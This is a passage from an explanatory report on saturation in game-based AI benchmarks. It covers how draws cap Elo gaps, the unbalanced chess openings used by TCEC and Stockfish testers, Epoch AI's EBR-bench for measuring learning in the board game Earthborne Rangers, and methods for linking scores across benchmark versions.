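Both studies mainly cover tests with a maximum score. Doerschuk-Tiberi et al. and the developer of mage-bench expect competition between models to prevent or at least delay saturation.

Head-to-head play continues to separate models as long as stronger play is possible and wins more games. Chess between language models easily meets both conditions, since specialised engines would beat all of them. But in the small card games that Shadarevian and colleagues solved, the leading models already lose almost nothing to perfect play, so a better model would gain little by playing closer to equilibrium.

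Draws are a problem even before anyone plays perfectly. Suppose two players draw a share d of their games and the stronger one wins all the others. Its score is 1 − d/2, so by the Elo formula its lead can't exceed

400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d).

Elo ratings have no built-in cap, but a high draw rate limits the gap between two players. The largest possible lead is 191 points with 50% draws, 35 with 90% and 17 with 95%. Poker produces few exact draws, but two players close to equilibrium are also hard to tell apart by their results, because they break even on average and luck decides who wins each match.

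A relative rating can also hide whether the whole field is improving. If every company replaces its model with one that is 200 points stronger and the evaluator drops the old models, the gaps stay the same and the leaderboard shows no progress. It would look the same if the new models were no better than the old ones, though luck might still produce a new leader. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by playing the new models against older models or fixed programs.

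An evaluator can check whether a game has reached its ceiling by having the leading model play against itself at a higher effort setting. If the extra effort wins more games, stronger play still improves results. If it doesn't, a specialised program may show whether better play can no longer win more games or the model just can't use the extra effort.

### How chess testers dealt with draws

Computer chess ran into this problem years ago. According to the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which holds long matches between the strongest programs, nearly 90% of games end in draws when closely matched programs play long games from balanced openings. If 95 games out of 100 are draws, the champion may have won three and lost two, which could easily be luck.

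TCEC's organisers therefore start games from openings that favour one side, and each program plays every opening from both sides. A stronger program can win with the better side and draw with the worse one, which gives it 1½ points out of 2. If the opening is too balanced, both games end in draws, and if it is too one-sided, each program wins once. Either way the programs tie, and the organisers can't tell which is better.

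The draw rate in TCEC's final match fell from 78% in season 20 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 20 superfinal statistics*, 2021) to 50% in season 25 (My TCEC Experience, *Season 25 superfinal statistics*, 2023). The programs had hardly become weaker, so the likely reason is that the openings were more one-sided.

Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines in Berlin, builds collections of unbalanced openings from human games. Pohl, in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, reports matches of 1,000 games between the engines Stockfish 16 and Torch 1. A third engine estimated White's advantage in pawns:

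| Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Stockfish's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | 15 |
| White ahead by 0.85 to 0.94 | 335 | 569 | 96 | 85 |
| White ahead by 1.05 to 1.14 | 425 | 356 | 219 | 73 |

With the usual 5% significance and 80% power, an evaluator would need about 330 games from balanced openings to show that Stockfish is better. About 50 would be enough with the first set of unbalanced openings. The more extreme set produces fewer draws but a smaller lead, because the engines more often win one game each from the same opening. Pohl recommends openings that produce between 45% and 60% draws.

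Stockfish's developers adopted unbalanced openings for testing changes to their program. Pohl (2021) announced the switch in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* and expected draws to fall from around 90% to around 50%. The project warned in a note that the new openings would slightly favour changes that help in sharp positions, so changing the test could also change the kind of program the developers produced.

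The switch also made ratings harder to compare. Stockfish's lead over Torch grew from 15 points to 85, although neither program had changed. In *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021), the engine developer Larry Kaufman warned that if some testers use unbalanced openings and others don't, a top engine's rating depends largely on how many games it played from each kind.

Unbalanced openings can also stop working as engines improve. In *UHO Draw Death?* (September 2022), Kappe wrote that the top ten or so engines had become so strong that more pairs of games seemed to be ending 1–1. The openings still had a large effect in 2025. In *COMPLETED* (2025), a forum user called Modern Times compared an ordinary tournament, where about 93% of games were drawn, with one that used unbalanced openings, where 58% (424 of 728) were drawn. White won 303 of the other games and Black won one, so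 to gain an advantage an engine almost always had to win with White and draw with Black.

No choice of openings can separate two perfect players, because every position has a fixed result under perfect play. Unbalanced openings make small mistakes more likely to change the result, so they help only while players still make mistakes. Language models make enough mistakes at chess that evaluators don't yet need unbalanced openings to compare them. Evaluators may need them sooner for checkers, because perfect play from the usual starting position leads to a draw.

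### What each response costs

Raising the difficulty or using a stronger opponent is often the easiest change to make, because the game and the harness stay the same. But a new model's 20% at Slay the Spire's hardest setting can't be compared directly with an older model's 60% at the easiest. To compare models, the evaluator has to test some older ones at the new setting or keep testing new ones at the old setting. The same applies to a new opponent.

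Scoring efficiency may not require new games. ARC-AGI-3 caps its score, so the score doesn't show most of GPT-6 Astra's lead over people in efficiency. An evaluator with the game logs could rank models by their action counts and apply the same measure to older models, even those no longer available. Dollar costs are less stable because companies change their prices, so the evaluator should also record how much text each model wrote. But efficiency is a different ability from winning, and it is hard to compare between models that finish different levels.

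Switching to new games removes any advantage models have from knowing the old ones, but it makes raw scores difficult to compare. Rankings may be more stable. When Shadarevian and colleagues replaced their card games with new ones from the same generator, the order of the models hardly changed. A designer who switches to a completely different game can't assume the order will hold, as Game Arena's conflicting results in chess and Dots and Boxes show.

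Retiring a benchmark reduces comparability the most because it ends the series of scores. Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance when they will revise, expand or retire a benchmark. They also point out that saturation can be good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the skill. An evaluator can retire a benchmark for the leading models and keep it for smaller ones. ARC-AGI-3, for example, still clearly separates smaller models.

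### EBR-bench and learning from practice

Evaluators can also measure how much a model improves with practice instead of only how well it plays. Epoch AI's EBR-bench does this with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, consists almost entirely of cards and can take dozens of playthroughs to master. The benchmark covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced player two to four hours. The score is the number of objectives completed out of 21.

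Players build a deck of 24 cards before they start. Obstacles and hostile creatures cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI found that an expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and got fewer than eight rounds. That is not much better than random play, which gets about five.

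A standard run consists of ten playthroughs. The first eight are for learning, and the model's score is the better of the last two. Epoch AI now repeats each run five times. The model has the rules, a map, a tool for looking up cards and a folder for notes. The software summarises the model's history several times per playthrough, so the model has to write down any details it will need later.

To measure learning, Epoch AI also gives the model a separate run of only two playthroughs, both of which count. The learning score is the result after ten playthroughs minus the result of this short run, so a model that plays well from the start but doesn't improve gets no credit for learning.

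Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its designers' personal and professional networks to compare with the models, and two dropped out early. Participants received $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores, and played a text version with the same information the models had. Like the models, they were given ten playthroughs, but they could stop sooner if they had said in advance which two would be scored. The highest human score so far is 21 out of 21.

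People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI calculates their learning as the best score from their last two playthroughs minus the best score from their first two. This would exaggerate human learning if players hadn't tried to score at first, but Epoch AI reviewed the games and found no sign of that.

The models' results soon changed, but at launch in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. They tried few decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's strategy guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So they had trouble carrying out good strategies as well as discovering them.

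By October, Claude Opus 5.5 in one experimental setting was completing five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two. Other leading models had learning scores of two to three. Ou later reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, by almost as much as humans. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result for Claude Opus 5.5, unless Ou meant only the standard setting.

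Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has also seen frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best. GPT-6 Astra's first results relied on the since-banned card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human participant used the same card, and the human tests ended a month before the ban, so the top human score may be too high a standard for the current version.

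Generality Labs praised the game's design but was less convinced that the benchmark brings out models' full ability to learn. It found that models' notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes and contradictions, and suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill it wants to measure. A low learning score can therefore mean that a model keeps poor notes, even if it could have learned more with help.

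Learning scores can saturate too. A model that completes 18 objectives in the short run can gain at most three more from practice. As models become better at unfamiliar games from the start, their learning scores may fall even if they learn just as well, so evaluators need to publish both the short-run score and the learning score.

### Keeping the series continuous

EBR-bench went through four versions between July and September 2026. Epoch AI first averaged the scored playthroughs, then switched to the better of the last two. In August, it began testing models with two thresholds for summarising the history and kept the better result. In September, it returned to a single threshold and banned one card. It still reports the better of the two results for older models, which gives them a slight advantage because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high.

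Epoch AI limited the damage by retesting GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 without the card. It also checked that the ban had no significant effect on several leading models other than GPT-6 Astra. It is best to run such tests before companies withdraw the older models.

Testing the same models on both versions shows how their rating scales are related. Suppose three models have ratings of 300, 400 and 500 on the old version and 120, 230 and 310 on the new one. The new ratings are lower by 180, 170 and 190 points, so adding 180 to them puts them roughly on the old scale. If the new ratings were instead 100, 300 and 500, the gaps between models would be twice as large, and adding a constant wouldn't work. Unbalanced chess openings stretch the scale in this way. The evaluator should therefore use at least three models of clearly different strength.

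Each link between versions adds uncertainty. If each link has a standard error of 10 points and the errors are independent, a chain of four links has a standard error of √4 × 10, or 20 points. Testing a few models on both the oldest and newest versions avoids some of this accumulation.

Fixed programs are more dependable links, because an evaluator can keep a copy of an engine or a model with downloadable weights. Pohl (2026) tests each new development version of Stockfish in 3,000 games against the latest official release, which in November was Stockfish 19. When a new release becomes the anchor, Pohl can have it play the old one to connect the results. For a language model benchmark, the anchors should include some opponents that current models beat and some that they don't, so at least a few stay useful as models improve.

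If no model or program has played both versions, the evaluator should publish them as separate series. Epoch AI combines 59 benchmarks into an index of general ability that covers 264 models, and its *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, separately. EBR-bench is in the index, so its scores also help place models on a scale that could outlast EBR-bench itself.

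Long series of benchmark results are valuable because few benchmarks cover many generations of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* names this shortage as the limiting factor in its analysis. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but doing so in practice would require a steady supply of comparable results.

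After a model is no longer available, evaluators can still use stored game records to correct a scoring error, add a measure of efficiency or recalculate every rating with a different anchor. They can't use the records to find out how the model would have played a new game.
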